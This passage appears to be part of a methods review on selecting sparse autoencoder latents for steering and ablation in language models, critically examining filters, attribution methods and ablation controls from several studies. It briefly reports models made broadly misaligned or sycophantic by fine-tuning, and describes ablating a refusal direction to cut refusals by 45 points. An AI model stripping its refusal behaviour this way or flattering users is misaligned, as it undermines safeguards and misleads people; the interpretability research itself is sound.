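The calculation doesn't require any text or running the model. For the 65,536 latents of a Qwen3-8B layer and a vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens, it takes roughly as much arithmetic as 50 forward passes on 100-token prompts.

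Projecting a latent's decoder direction through the unembedding matrix assumes that the direction reaches the output unchanged. This is true in the last layer, but a direction written in an earlier layer also affects what later layers compute. The projection doesn't show how often or how strongly the latent fires. Even a random vector has ten top tokens, so a filter needs a minimum logit as well as a list of tokens.

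### A keyword filter

Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, turned the logit lens into a filter that discards over 99 per cent of latents. They worked with two models that write out their reasoning before answering, and looked for latents that would make a model adopt a strategy such as backtracking or checking an answer by another method. Their procedure, SAE-Steering, begins as follows:

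1. Find passages by hand in which the model uses the strategy, and take their most frequent words as keywords.
2. Compute the logit lens for all 65,536 latents, leaving out the normalisation.
3. Keep a latent if at least two of its top ten tokens are keywords and each of those keywords gets a logit contribution above 0.1.

Across five strategies, 143 latents passed for a DeepSeek model based on Llama-8B and 357 for Qwen3-8B. When Fang and colleagues steered with these latents, 61 per cent could bring about a strategy in the DeepSeek model and 52 per cent in Qwen3-8B. For equally long lists from an activation-based ranking, which favours latents that fire more strongly on keywords than on other tokens, the figures were only 33 and 27 per cent.

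Fang and colleagues describe the filter as having high recall, but they measured only its precision. Recall also depends on how many useful latents the filter discarded, and it discarded so many latents that even a small fraction of useful ones would matter. If one in 500 of the discarded latents in the DeepSeek model could control a strategy, the filter would have missed about 130, more than the roughly 87 it found. Steering with a few hundred randomly chosen discarded latents would give a first idea of the rate.

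The SAEs in the main experiments were on the last layer, where the assumption behind the logit lens holds. Only the normalisation and the unembedding follow that layer, so adding a direction there can only shift the logits. Steering with the best latents brought about the strategy in 76 per cent of cases on competition mathematics, while simply raising the logits of the keywords did so in 41 per cent. They conclude that the latents encode deeper strategy concepts, but the advantage must come from the direction's effect on the logits of other tokens, or from the size of the shift.

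They also applied the filter to other layers of Qwen3-8B. Few latents passed in the first third of the network and many in the last third, and the best latents from early layers steered poorly. The filter could explain both patterns, because the logit lens is least reliable in early layers and they steered only with latents that had passed.

### Direct logit attribution

Direct logit attribution multiplies the latent's activation on a particular text by the effect of its direction on a chosen pair of logits. For tokens $a$ and $b$ with unembedding vectors $u_a$ and $u_b$, it is

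$$A_j(x) = \frac{f_j(x)\,(\gamma \odot d_j)\cdot(u_a - u_b)}{r(x)}$$

where $\gamma$ holds the learned weights of the final normalisation, $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, and $r(x)$ is the number by which the normalisation divides. If a latent has an activation of 6, its direction has an alignment of 0.5 with the difference, and $r(x)$ is 10, its attribution is 0.3. That multiplies the ratio of the two probabilities by $e^{0.3}$, or about 1.35.

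One forward pass per prompt gives the attributions of all latents. For an SAE on the last layer, these attributions add up exactly to the logit difference once the bias and the SAE's error are included, so we can check how much of that difference a shortlist accounts for.

The formula treats $r(x)$ as fixed, although removing a latent changes it slightly. More seriously, only latents at the position where the model makes its prediction have a direct path to the logits. Suppose the model has to continue "The teachers near the desk" with "are" or "is". A latent for plural nouns fires on "teachers", but the model makes its prediction at "desk". The latent's direct attribution is zero, even if the model depends on it, because attention in a later layer has to carry the information to "desk".

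### The output score

Arad and colleagues test each latent by running the model. They define two scores, both based on the latent's top 20 logit-lens tokens, $\ell_j$. The input score measures whether the latent fires on those same tokens. They take between 20 and 100 sentences in which the latent fires strongly, collect the token with the highest activation in each (the set $T$), and compute

$$S_{\text{in}} = \frac{|\{t \in T : t \in \ell_j\}|}{|T|}$$

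The output score measures whether amplifying the latent makes those tokens more probable. The prompt is "In my experience,", and the intervention raises the latent's activation by 10 times the largest activation of any latent at that point. If $\ell^*$ is the logit-lens token that the model then ranks highest, with rank $r$ and probability $p$ in a vocabulary of size $V$, the score is the change in

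$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r(\ell^*)}{V}\right) p(\ell^*)$$

The prompt suggests no particular topic, so the value is close to zero before the intervention and one pass per latent is enough. The rank has little effect in practice because Gemma's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens, so a token ranked 1,000th still keeps 99.6 per cent of its weight. An output score of 0.1 therefore means amplification gives one of the latent's 20 tokens a probability of about 10 per cent.

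They sampled 100 latents from each layer of Gemma-2 2B and 9B, 2,600 and 4,200 in total. In the first half of the network, input scores tended to be high and output scores close to zero. In the last third the pattern reversed, and in the layers between, both scores were low. Few latents scored highly on both, and these often promoted words associated with the concept instead of words that name it. For example, steering with a "contact" latent made the model repeat "lenses".

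To test whether the score predicts steering, they steered with each latent on 50 neutral openings and counted how often its 20 tokens appeared among the next 20 generated. The average was 0.5 to 0.6 tokens per text for all latents and 1.1 to 1.4 for those with output scores above 0.9. A threshold of 0.01 removed about 60 per cent of the latents and raised the average by about 0.4 tokens, while random subsets of the same size brought no significant gain. The score also helped within the later layers alone, so it isn't just a substitute for choosing a late layer. But the test is partly circular, because it counts the same tokens whose probability the output score measures.

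### AxBench and the number of survivors

AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods, avoids that circularity. It pairs each concept with a latent whose description matches the concept. A judge model gives the steered text three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The steering score is their harmonic mean, which is zero if any rating is zero. Arad and colleagues used 1,000 concept-latent pairs from layers 20 and 31 of the instruction-tuned Gemma-2 9B. They chose the steering strength on five instructions and computed the score on five others. They took the results for the other methods from the original benchmark.

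| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE latents, no filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Output score at least 0.0001 | 0.325 | 0.401 |
| Output score at least 0.001 | 0.373 | 0.415 |
| Output score at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| Output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| SAE latents in the original benchmark | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| ReFT-r1 (one direction, trained on labelled texts) | 0.630 | 0.401 |
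| LoRA (small trained additions to the model's weights) | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| LoReFT (a trained edit to the activations) | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

In their published abstract, Arad and colleagues claim a two- to threefold improvement, enough to match existing supervised methods. The threefold figure compares their filtered results with the original benchmark's SAE results, but their own unfiltered scores were already much higher than the benchmark's. They suggest that different instructions or an unstable judge could explain the difference. In their own runs, the strictest filter multiplied the score by 1.9 at layer 20 and by 1.2 at layer 31. At layer 20, the filtered latents still scored lower than all three trained methods in the table and about half as high as prompting.

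The comparison also depends on how many concepts survived each threshold, and Arad and colleagues do not give the counts. A filter can raise the average just by dropping the concepts whose latents steer badly, and the other methods had to handle every concept. The averages do set a limit. If a share $s$ of the concepts at layer 20 survived with a mean of 0.546, the others must average

$$\frac{0.293 - 0.546\,s}{1-s}$$

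This can't be negative, so at most 54 per cent survived. The share is probably much lower, because a threshold of only 0.01 removed 60 per cent of the random latents, and layer 20 of 42 is in the half of the network where output scores tend to be close to zero. If a quarter survived and the dropped concepts counted as failures, the overall score would be 0.14, less than half the unfiltered score. The drop from 0.373 to 0.338 at a stricter threshold suggests the averages are noisy.

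The result shows that the output score predicts which latents steer well, but not that SAEs can compete with LoRA on an arbitrary concept. A fair comparison would score LoRA and prompting only on the concepts whose latents pass the filter, or search for another latent whenever the filter rejects a concept's first one.

AxBench also tests the activation statistics directly. One of its SAE methods picks the latent with the highest AUROC on labelled examples of the concept. This method scored 0.186 at layer 20, no better than choosing the latent by its description.

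### The change in next-token confidence

The output score gives a latent no credit for promoting tokens outside its own list of 20. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, propose a measure that needs no list. They define the model's confidence from its $k$ most probable next tokens, and take the change when the experimenter amplifies latent $j$:

$$C_k(p) = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log p_{(i)}, \qquad \Delta C_k = C_k(p_{\text{amplified}}) - C_k(p_{\text{normal}})$$

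A lower $C_k$ means the model is more confident. Here $k=1$, so the measure is the change in the negative log-probability of the top token. The prompt is again a short neutral opening. A large change in either direction makes a latent a candidate. This assumes that latents useful for steering have a large effect on the next token, but a latent that makes the output incoherent can also have a large effect.

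They tried this on 90 SAEs for three models and computed steering scores in the AxBench manner, using 100 latents per SAE:

| Selection | Gemma-2 2B | Qwen-2.5 3B | Gemma-2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Change in confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

They report an average improvement of 52.5 per cent over the output score. The averages in the table imply 41, 37 and 13 per cent, so the larger figure presumably averages over individual SAEs or groups of them. The comparison is probably too favourable, because for each SAE they steered with several subsets of latents, some very small, and kept the best. The highest of several noisy averages would beat the overall average even if the ranking were random. Computing the final score on a separate set of prompts would remove this advantage.

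The intervention leaves the other latents unchanged in the main text but sets them to zero in the appendix, so anyone who reuses the measure also has to choose between the two versions. Both multiply the latent's activation by 10, which has no effect if the latent is inactive on the neutral prompt. Adding a fixed amount, as in the output score, avoids this problem.

### Interpretability as a guide to steering

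Wang and colleagues used the 90 SAEs mainly to test whether SAEs with more interpretable latents are also better for steering. They scored interpretability by having a judge model write a description of each latent from example texts and then predict which other texts would activate it. For each SAE, they averaged the interpretability scores and, separately, the steering scores. Kendall's rank correlation between the two averages, which compares every pair of SAEs, was 0.298. If there are no ties, the more interpretable SAE was also better for steering in 65 per cent of pairs, against 50 per cent by chance.

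The correlation varied with the number of latents active per token. It was 0.54 with about 50 active latents and −0.22 with about 520. The conference version, *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), gives 95 per cent intervals of 0.16 to 0.87 and −0.59 to 0.16, respectively. Each group contains only 15 SAEs, so the reversal may be due to chance.

After selection by confidence, the correlation was about zero. The first version compared interpretability with each SAE's percentage gain from selection, which is a poor test because the less interpretable SAEs tended to start with lower scores, and a low starting score makes a large percentage gain easier. According to its outline, the conference version uses the steering score after selection instead, and the correlation is again close to zero. Both results concern averages over SAEs, so they don't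 settle whether, within one dictionary, a latent with a clear description steers better than one without.

### Gradients and attribution patching

A gradient shows how much an output would change if each activation changed slightly. One backward pass through the model gives the gradient $g$ of a chosen output $m$ with respect to the residual stream. The dot product $g \cdot d_j$ then gives the sensitivity of $m$ to latent $j$, so one pass is enough to estimate the effect of every latent.

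The method grew out of activation patching, in which the experimenter replaces one activation with its value from another prompt and measures the change in the output. Attribution patching estimates that change without performing the replacement. If latent $j$ goes from $f_j$ to $f_j'$,

$$m(f_j') - m(f_j) \approx (f_j' - f_j)\,(g\cdot d_j)$$

This is a first-order Taylor estimate, which assumes that the output changes linearly with the slope at the current activation. Setting $f_j' = 0$ estimates the effect of zero ablation. Unlike the logit lens, the estimate includes effects that pass through later layers and other token positions, because the gradient covers those paths.

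The estimate fails when the slope changes a lot between the latent's current activation and zero. Suppose the output depends on one latent through an S-shaped curve, $m = 1/(1+e^{-(f-4)})$, and the latent's activation is 10. Ablating it lowers $m$ from 0.998 to 0.018, a drop of 0.98. But the curve is almost flat at 10, so the estimated drop, the slope times 10, is only 0.025.

Integrated gradients reduce this error by averaging the slope over $N$ points between the two values:

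$$m(f_j') - m(f_j) \approx \frac{f_j' - f_j}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \left.\frac{\partial m}{\partial f_j}\right|_{f_j + \frac{k-1/2}{N}(f_j' - f_j)}$$

With 10 points, the estimate for the example is 0.98, which is correct to two decimal places. Moving all the latents along the path together takes only $N$ forward and backward passes per prompt. Marks and colleagues used both kinds of estimate in *Sparse Feature Circuits* to find candidate latents for their circuits.

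Scoring a whole dictionary takes less compute with gradients than with the one-pass scores, which need a separate pass for each latent. The table again assumes 65,536 latents.

| Estimate | Runs of the model | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | None | Later layers leave the direction unchanged |
| Direct logit attribution, 200 prompts | 200 forward | Only the direct path to the logits matters |
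| Gradient attribution, 200 prompts | 200 forward and 200 backward | The effect grows in proportion to the change |
| Integrated gradients, 10 points, 200 prompts | 2,000 forward and 2,000 backward | Ten points are enough to follow the curve |
| Output score, one prompt | 65,536 forward | The logit-lens tokens describe the effect, and one neutral prompt is enough |
| Change in confidence, one prompt | 65,537 forward | Useful latents change the top token's probability, and one neutral prompt is enough |

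Computing the output scores would take 22 minutes at 50 passes a second. Arad and colleagues report 6 seconds per latent on one graphics card, and at that rate the scores would take four and a half days, so an efficient implementation is worth the effort.

### OpenAI's latent attribution

Dupre la Tour and Mossing apply the Taylor estimate to whole completions. Let $L$ be the log-loss of a completion, meaning the negative logarithm of its probability, and $g_t$ the gradient of $L$ with respect to the activation vector $x_t$ at token $t$. Replacing the projection on $d_j$ with its average over many prompts, $\bar x \cdot d_j$, should then change the loss by about

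$$\delta_{j,t} = -(g_t\cdot d_j)\,\big((x_t - \bar x)\cdot d_j\big)$$

A positive $\delta$ means that the completion would become less probable without the latent. $\delta$ is large only if the output is sensitive to the latent's direction and that direction is unusually active in this text.

Many latents support any completion, for example by keeping the grammar correct. To remove them, the method compares completions in pairs. The researchers sample the model repeatedly on the same prompt until they have one completion $C$ with the bad behaviour and one, $C'$, without it. They compute $\delta$ for both, subtract, and average over tokens and pairs. They define $\delta$ over the tokens of the prompt, where the activations are identical for both completions because the model has not yet started writing. The difference therefore simplifies to

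$$\delta_{j,t} - \delta'_{j,t} = \big(\nabla_{x_t}[\log p(C) - \log p(C')]\cdot d_j\big)\,\big((x_t-\bar x)\cdot d_j\big)$$

This estimates the latent's effect on the choice between the two completions, and is the whole-text counterpart of the difference between two logits. The estimate would be zero for a latent that becomes active only after the model has started to write.

The method needs only one model, but that model must show the behaviour on some samples and not on others. The first case study used 35 pairs from a model that had become more broadly misaligned after being fine-tuned to give false health information. The second used 148 pairs from a model that sometimes validated users' beliefs inappropriately.

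The alternative, ranking latents by activation difference, requires a second, well-behaved model for comparison. The top 100 latents in this ranking included fewer that could steer a model than the top 100 by attribution, and their average effect was smaller. Dupre la Tour and Mossing expect the gap to be wider when fine-tuning teaches a model many things at once.

The same latent came first in both attribution rankings and had the strongest steering effect among the latents on both lists. Steering with it raised misalignment by 53 per cent and undesirable validation by 40 per cent. These effects were measured on newly generated text, so they are much stronger evidence than the attribution. The latent is called the "provocative" feature because its top logit-lens tokens include "outrage", "screaming" and "unacceptable", and the texts that activate it most are heated political arguments.

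### Testing attributions against interventions

Attribution methods often agree on which latents matter, but this agreement may not confirm that their rankings are correct. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, 2026) compared attribution rankings with the measured effects of interventions. SHAP is a widely used method that gives each input its average contribution over all the orders in which the inputs could be added. The study used film-review sentences, GPT-2 Small and an SAE with 32,768 latents on layer 7.

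The attributions explained the predictions of two probes trained on the latents, one linear and the other a small neural network. To measure a latent's actual effect, Xie and Al-Moubayed steered with it and recorded the change in GPT-2's logit difference ("wonderful" minus "awful"). They did this for 116 latents that had a non-zero weight in the linear probe and fired on at least 5 per cent of sentences.

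For the neural probe, the rankings from SHAP, integrated gradients and a single gradient correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80, but with the size of the measured effects at only 0.20 to 0.28. None predicted the direction of the effect. For the linear probe, the three methods give identical results by definition, with a correlation of 0.26 for size and −0.05 for direction. The probe's plain weights had a higher correlation with direction, at 0.41. When Xie and Al-Moubayed repeated the test on ten random sets of 20 latents, no correlation remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests.

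In the linear case, a latent's score on one sentence is $w_j(x_j - b_j)$, where $w_j$ is its weight, $x_j$ its activation on that sentence, and $b_j$ its average activation in 100 training sentences. Averaged over 2,000 similar sentences, $x_j - b_j$ should be almost zero, so its sign depends on which 100 sentences formed the baseline. This explains why the averaged scores failed to predict direction. Scores for individual sentences avoid this problem, and they predicted direction better than the averages in the experiments. A project that needs one signed score per latent should average over texts that differ systematically from the baseline.

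In a further test, they added a short clause with an emotional word to 100 sentences and deleted the only emotional word from another 100. They checked whether the attributions could identify the latents whose activation had changed. The AUROC was 0.79 for added words but 0.52 for deleted words, barely better than chance. They suspect that a deletion spreads small changes over many latents. Latents that stop activating after the edit may also get scores too small to stand out.

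These results are weaker evidence against OpenAI's method than they seem, because they come from attributions for a probe, whereas Dupre la Tour and Mossing take the gradient of the language model's own loss. A probe can rely on latents that the language model ignores, so its attributions may describe the probe correctly and still fail to predict the model's behaviour. The experiment does show, however, that agreement between attribution methods cannot replace an intervention.

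### What the estimates miss

The logit lens and direct attribution miss effects that pass through later layers. The output score can miss them too, even though computing it involves running the whole model. One latent in layer 8 of Gemma-2 2B has forms of "primary" as its top tokens and an output score of 0.000005. With strong steering, the model wrote "school" over and over, as if the previous word had been "primary". The latent clearly affected the output, but "school" was not one of the tokens included in the score. Cases like this may partly explain the low output scores in the middle layers, and OpenAI found its provocative latent in a middle layer.

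Methods based on tokens also work poorly for behaviours that have no characteristic words. Backtracking comes with phrases such as "wait", but a flattering answer can use almost any vocabulary. A keyword list for undesirable validation would probably contain words of praise and agreement, which would have excluded the provocative latent, whose top tokens are words like "outrage" and "revolt". Yet no other latent on OpenAI's lists had a stronger effect on that behaviour. Paired completions are a better starting point here because they define the target by example. A shortlist can also combine the top latents from several methods, which adds little work if there is enough compute to ablate a few hundred.

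Nonlinear effects are hardest to detect when latents can substitute for one another. Suppose the output is $\min(1, f_1 + f_2)$ and both latents have an activation of 1. The gradient for each is zero, because a small decrease in one does not change the output. Integrated gradients give each latent a score of 0.5 if the two move along the path together. Ablating either latent alone leaves the output at 1, so a screen that ablates one latent at a time would reject both.

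## Screening by ablation

The earlier filters leave perhaps a few hundred latents, which researchers then ablate one at a time to find out which affect the model's output.

A screen usually has five steps:

1. Choose a measure of the behaviour and record it for the unedited model on every discovery prompt.
2. Ablate one latent, run the same prompts again and average the change. Repeat for every latent on the shortlist.
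3. Do the same with random latents that fire about as often and as strongly.
4. Keep the latents whose effect is larger than that of almost all the random ones.
5. Measure the survivors again on held-out prompts.

Ablating each of 300 shortlisted latents on 200 prompts takes 60,000 forward passes. Ablating 100 random latents on the same prompts adds 20,000, so the whole screen takes about 27 minutes at 50 passes a second.

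### Choosing a measure of behaviour

| Measure | Suited to | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | Answers of one token with a clear alternative | Ignores all other tokens |
| Log-loss of a fixed completion | Longer texts, still at one pass per prompt | Also responds to changes in grammar or topic |
| Task accuracy | Confirming that an effect matters in practice | Misses any change that doesn't flip an answer |
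| Judged text | Behaviours without characteristic words | Requires generating and grading text for every latent |

Accuracy is often too coarse for a first screen. In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) gave GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) prompts of the form "When Mary and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a book to". The correct next word is the name that appears only once, and Munigety measured its logit minus that of the repeated name. Munigety trained an SAE with 1,024 latents on layer 9 at the last token of such prompts. Each of the 16 names had at least one latent that fired strongly when the name was the answer and weakly when it was the repeated name.

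Ablating one of the ten most selective latents lowered the logit difference by about 0.7 on prompts where its name was the answer, and barely changed it on other prompts. The difference averaged 3.7 before ablation, so it was still about 3 afterwards. The right name remained about 20 times as likely as the wrong one, so accuracy could hardly fall.

Munigety then ablated the 15 most selective latents together. The logit difference fell from 3.71 to 3.33 and accuracy from 100 to 98.4 per cent, which would be one wrong answer in 64. Munigety concludes that the model has redundant pathways for the task, but the experiment doesn't test this. The ten most selective latents belong to ten different names, and each prompt has only one right answer, so ablating all ten removes at most one relevant latent per prompt. Their individual effects average 0.65 in the detailed results, so the expected fall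 over 16 names is $0.65 \times 10/16 = 0.41$, close to the measured 0.39. Testing for redundancy would require ablating several latents for the same name.

A score can also reflect something other than the ability being tested. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, scored mathematics answers from a small Qwen model in two ways. Strict accuracy required the right answer in a particular format, while lenient accuracy ignored the format. When they steered the base model with latents that reinforcement learning had amplified, strict accuracy rose from 5.0 to 19.2 per cent, but lenient accuracy changed only modestly. With the strict score alone, these formatting latents would have looked like latents for mathematics, and an ablation screen that uses a strict score has the same problem.

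Measures that summarise a whole test set tend to hide small effects. In *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)*, Miao, Cho and Ungar (2026) ablated 300 latents one at a time to test whether any controlled how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. They had chosen the latents by how often they fired and how well they correlated with errors in the model's confidence. They measured the effect of each ablation by the change in expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across 25 bins of answers grouped by confidence. The mean change was 0.000125, and the middle half of the latents fell between −0.000048 and 0.000283. On 2,800 questions, the size of their MMLU test set, one answer changing from right to wrong can move the error by 1/2,800, or 0.00036, which is more than the mean change.

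They conclude that information about correctness is spread over many latents. The result fits that conclusion, but it would also fit if a few latents carried the same information and could substitute for one another, or if the model made little use of that information. Measuring the change in the log-probability of the right answer on each question would have been more sensitive to small, consistent effects.

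### Why a probe cannot stand in for the model

Some studies ablate latents and measure the effect on a probe instead of on the model's output. In *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, Diera and Scherp (2026) trained probes to recognise whether two words were, for example, synonyms or antonyms. They then ablated the latents with the largest probe coefficients and measured how much the probe's preference for the correct relation fell.

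If a linear probe takes latent activations as its input, setting latent $j$ to zero lowers the probe's score by exactly $\beta_j f_j$, the latent's coefficient times its activation. With a coefficient of 0.5 and an activation of 4, the score falls by 2, even if no later layer of the model uses the latent. Diera and Scherp state that they make no claim about the model's own predictions. Their results can show which latents carry information about a relation, but selecting latents for control or explanation requires measuring changes in the model's logits or text.

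CORAL's main method also relies on a probe, which predicts how far the model's probability for each answer is from the truth. The method adds this correction directly to the probabilities, so the model's later layers never receive it. Accuracy improved by 10 per cent on average, which shows that the activations contain useful information about correctness. Miao and colleagues contrast these gains with the tiny effects of single ablations, but the gains don't show that the model itself uses that information.

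### Zero, mean and the reconstruction error

Zero ablation suits a sparse latent because the latent is usually zero, but it can be an extreme change for a dense one. If a latent's activation averages 50 with a standard deviation of 5, setting it to zero moves it ten standard deviations from its average. Mean ablation sets it to 50, which removes only the variation between tokens.

For a sparse latent, zero ablation and mean ablation are nearly the same where the latent fires. A latent that fires on 2 per cent of tokens with an activation of 10 has a mean of 0.2, so mean ablation also adds 0.2 on the 98 per cent of tokens where the latent was silent. Editing only the tokens where the latent fires, as Du and colleagues do, avoids this. If the purpose is to explain the difference between the two sides of a contrast set, the mean should come from the negative texts.

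The edit should leave the SAE's reconstruction error in place. With $m$ as the chosen measure, the effect of ablating latent $j$ is

$$E_j = m(x - f_j d_j) - m(x)$$

If the experimenter passes the reconstruction $\hat x$ to the next layer instead of $x$ and compares the result with the unedited model, the measured change is

$$m(\hat x - f_j d_j) - m(x) = \big[m(\hat x - f_j d_j) - m(\hat x)\big] + \big[m(\hat x) - m(x)\big]$$

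Only the first bracket depends on the latent. The second is the effect of replacing the activations with the reconstruction, so it is the same for every latent. It doesn't change the ranking, but it can make every latent look important. Miao and colleagues subtract latents from the reconstruction, so if their baseline was the unedited model, even their mean change of 0.000125 could come from the second bracket. Using $m(\hat x)$ as the baseline removes that term, but the model still runs on an imperfect copy of its activations.

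Even with the error in place, subtracting $f_j d_j$ may not bring the latent to zero when the SAE's encoder is run again, because the encoder and decoder directions differ. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, had to make the change along one latent's decoder direction about 3.5 times as large as requested before the encoder's output changed by the full amount. A plain subtraction would therefore have lowered the encoder's output by less than a third of the latent's activation. But matching the requested activations more closely is not necessarily better, because later layers take the residual stream as input, not the encoder's output. In their test of latents for subject-verb agreement, an edit that almost exactly matched the requested values reproduced 80 per cent of the behaviour, while one that simply added the change along the decoder directions reproduced 95 per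 cent. A report should therefore give the exact edit.

### Matched random controls

Almost any edit to the residual stream changes the output a little. Matched random controls show how large a change to expect from latents that have nothing to do with the behaviour. For each shortlisted latent, the researcher draws random latents with a similar firing rate and average activation and ablates them on the same prompts. With $K$ controls, the share that do at least as well gives an empirical p-value:

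$$p_j = \frac{1 + \#\{k : |E_k| \ge |E_j|\}}{K+1}$$

With 99 controls, the smallest possible value is 0.01. In a large shortlist, latents with similar statistics can share a pool of controls.

McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) used such a control on a group of latents in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*. They steered Llama-3.3-70B towards an irrelevant topic while it answered a question. Sometimes the model wrote something like "wait, that's not right", started again and gave a better answer, even though the steering continued. To find latents involved in this self-correction, they compared responses paired with their own prompts against the same responses paired with other prompts. This comparison gave 26 latents.

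Setting all 26 latents to zero reduced the share of responses with a second attempt from 7.4 to 5.5 per cent, and the share with a successful correction from 3.8 to 2.8 per cent. With almost 4,900 responses in each condition, that is about 50 fewer corrections. First attempts scored about the same, 26.3 points out of 100 before ablation and 27.4 after, so the ablation had not simply damaged the model. Ablating three random sets of 26 latents instead, on the same prompts with the same random seeds, gave a successful correction rate of 4.2 per cent, slightly above the rate without ablation.

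The control is good evidence that these latents matter more than arbitrary ones, but it has two weaknesses. First, three random sets can't give an empirical p-value below 0.25, so the statistical strength of the result depends on the number of responses. If the responses were independent, the fall from 3.8 to 2.8 per cent would be about 2.8 standard errors. Second, McKenzie and colleagues matched the random latents to the 26 on unsteered responses, but the 26 fired 4.4 times as strongly in off-topic passages as in responses without self-correction. Ablating the random sets may therefore have removed less activity from the steered responses than ablating the 26 did. Matching on the texts used for the ablation would solve this.

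The experiment also doesn't show which of the 26 latents matter. About half fired more for off-topic text and the other half more for on-topic text, and ablating either half reduced corrections by a similar amount. McKenzie and colleagues had not expected this and do not claim to have found a detector for off-topic text.

### Thresholds and held-out prompts

A natural threshold is the effect that only 5 per cent of random controls exceed. It should apply in both directions, because a latent whose removal strengthens the behaviour may be useful for suppressing it.

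The selected effects will look larger than they are, just as the top scores in the statistical ranking do. If 300 latents each have a true average effect of zero, but the change caused by ablating them varies from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation of 0.7 logits, the largest average over 200 prompts will be about 0.14 logits. The reported effect should therefore come from prompts that were not used to choose the latent or the threshold.

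Held-out prompts should also differ in form. McKenzie and colleagues repeated their ablation on 20 new prompts from five other subjects. The model corrected itself in 5.0 per cent of responses, and ablation reduced this by 30 to 45 per cent, at least as much as on the original prompts.

Munigety's latents held up less well. When the sentences changed to the form "After Mary and Tom arrived at the shop, it was Tom who handed a book to", all ten latents still fired strongly, and each still perfectly separated prompts in which its name was the answer from prompts without the name. But the average effect of ablating them fell from 0.89 to 0.42 logits. The effect for the "Sid" latent fell from 0.85 to 0.08, while the effect for the "Mary" latent fell only from 0.92 to 0.74. Several latents had almost stopped affecting the output, which someone using them only as detectors would not have noticed.

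### Selectivity and ablation effect

Munigety also compared each latent's ablation effect with its selectivity, defined as its mean activation when the name was the answer divided by its mean activation when the name was the repeated one. The correlation over the ten latents was −0.56. This suggests that the most selective latents matter least, but ten points are too few to be sure, since the correlation would have to reach 0.63 in absolute size for a p-value below 0.05. A rank correlation, which gives less weight to extreme values, is only −0.41.

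The effects also varied between experiments. Munigety reports an average effect on the original prompts of 0.67 in one experiment and 0.89 in another. For "Sid", the most selective latent, the figures are 0.34 and 0.85, and using the higher one would weaken the correlation. Munigety also writes that the three most selective latents had the three smallest effects, but the paper's table shows that "Dan", the least selective of the ten, had a smaller effect than "Adam", the third most selective.

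A ratio is also a poor predictor of an ablation effect. The "Sid" latent has a ratio of 321 because it barely fires when Sid is the repeated name. The effect of ablating it on prompts where Sid is the answer depends on how strongly it fires there, which the ratio doesn't measure. The mean difference would have been a fairer comparison. The result is a reason not to skip the ablation and just keep the top few latents by selectivity. It doesn't settle whether selectivity is useful for choosing a shortlist from the whole dictionary, because all ten latents were already highly selective.

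### Latents that ablation wrongly rejects

Ablating latents one at a time misses those that can replace each other. In the earlier example, where the output is $\min(1, f_1+f_2)$ and both activations are 1, removing either latent alone leaves the output at 1, although removing both brings it to 0. More prompts or a lower threshold won't help, because the individual effect is exactly zero.

Ablating latents in pairs would detect two latents that each suffice alone, but a shortlist of 300 has 44,850 pairs. Testing them all on 200 prompts would take almost 9 million passes, or about two days at 50 passes a second, and would still miss cases where any one of three latents suffices. The co-activation stage can suggest which latents to ablate as a group.

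Later layers can also silently compensate for an ablated layer, according to McKenzie and colleagues' summary of what researchers call the Hydra effect. Che and Li cite earlier studies with similar findings for attention layers and attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between tokens. A latent is a much smaller target than a layer, so the amount of compensation may differ.

Direct logit attribution can help to detect self-repair. If a latent adds 2 logits to the right answer directly, but ablating it lowers the logit difference by only 0.5, something downstream has offset the other 1.5. This may be self-repair, or the latent may ordinarily have indirect effects that oppose its direct one. A latent with a large direct contribution and a small ablation effect is therefore worth checking again before removing it from the shortlist.

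The model may also hold the same information at other tokens or in other layers. Che and Li tested this with a direction in the residual stream that controls whether a model refuses an instruction. Zeroing the activations' projection on this direction at one layer and one token lowered refusals by 5 percentage points on 100 prompts. Removing the direction at every layer and token lowered them by 45 points. The two edits differ in both layers and tokens, so the comparison can't separate their effects, and the larger edit may also do more general damage. But the direction would have seemed hardly to matter in a screen that edits only the last token of the prompt. Ablating a latent at every token takes no extra passes and is a better default. It still leaves any copies in other layers, which a separate SAE would represent with its own latents.

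### Damage that looks like an effect

Ablation can also make a latent look more important than it is. Removing the latent's contribution may create a combination of activations that no real text produces, which may make the model worse at everything. A simple check is to run the same ablation on unrelated text, such as recipes. If the loss rises as much there as on the flattering answers under study, the latent isn't specific to flattery.

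Massive activations are a more systematic source of false positives. They are extremely large values in a few entries of the residual stream, concentrated at a few tokens. They help create attention sinks, which are tokens that attention heads attend to by default. Because the values are so large, most of the variance in the activations can lie along the first principal component. In the middle layer of GPT-2, that component accounts for 97 per cent of the variance.

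In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trained SAEs on the same activations with different random seeds. They ranked each SAE's latents by how much zero ablation raised the language-modelling loss, then checked whether the top 50 had counterparts with similar decoder directions in the other SAEs. On GPT-2, about 47 of the 50 had none. Across the five most affected models, between 43.5 and 48 had none, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 latents chosen at random, so the latents that seemed most important depended more on the random seed than randomly chosen ones did.

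Their explanation is that a TopK SAE can build one large component from many different sets of latents. A small example shows why ablating one of these is so harmful. Suppose the first axis is the principal component and the SAE represents the vector $(120, 0)$ with two latents:

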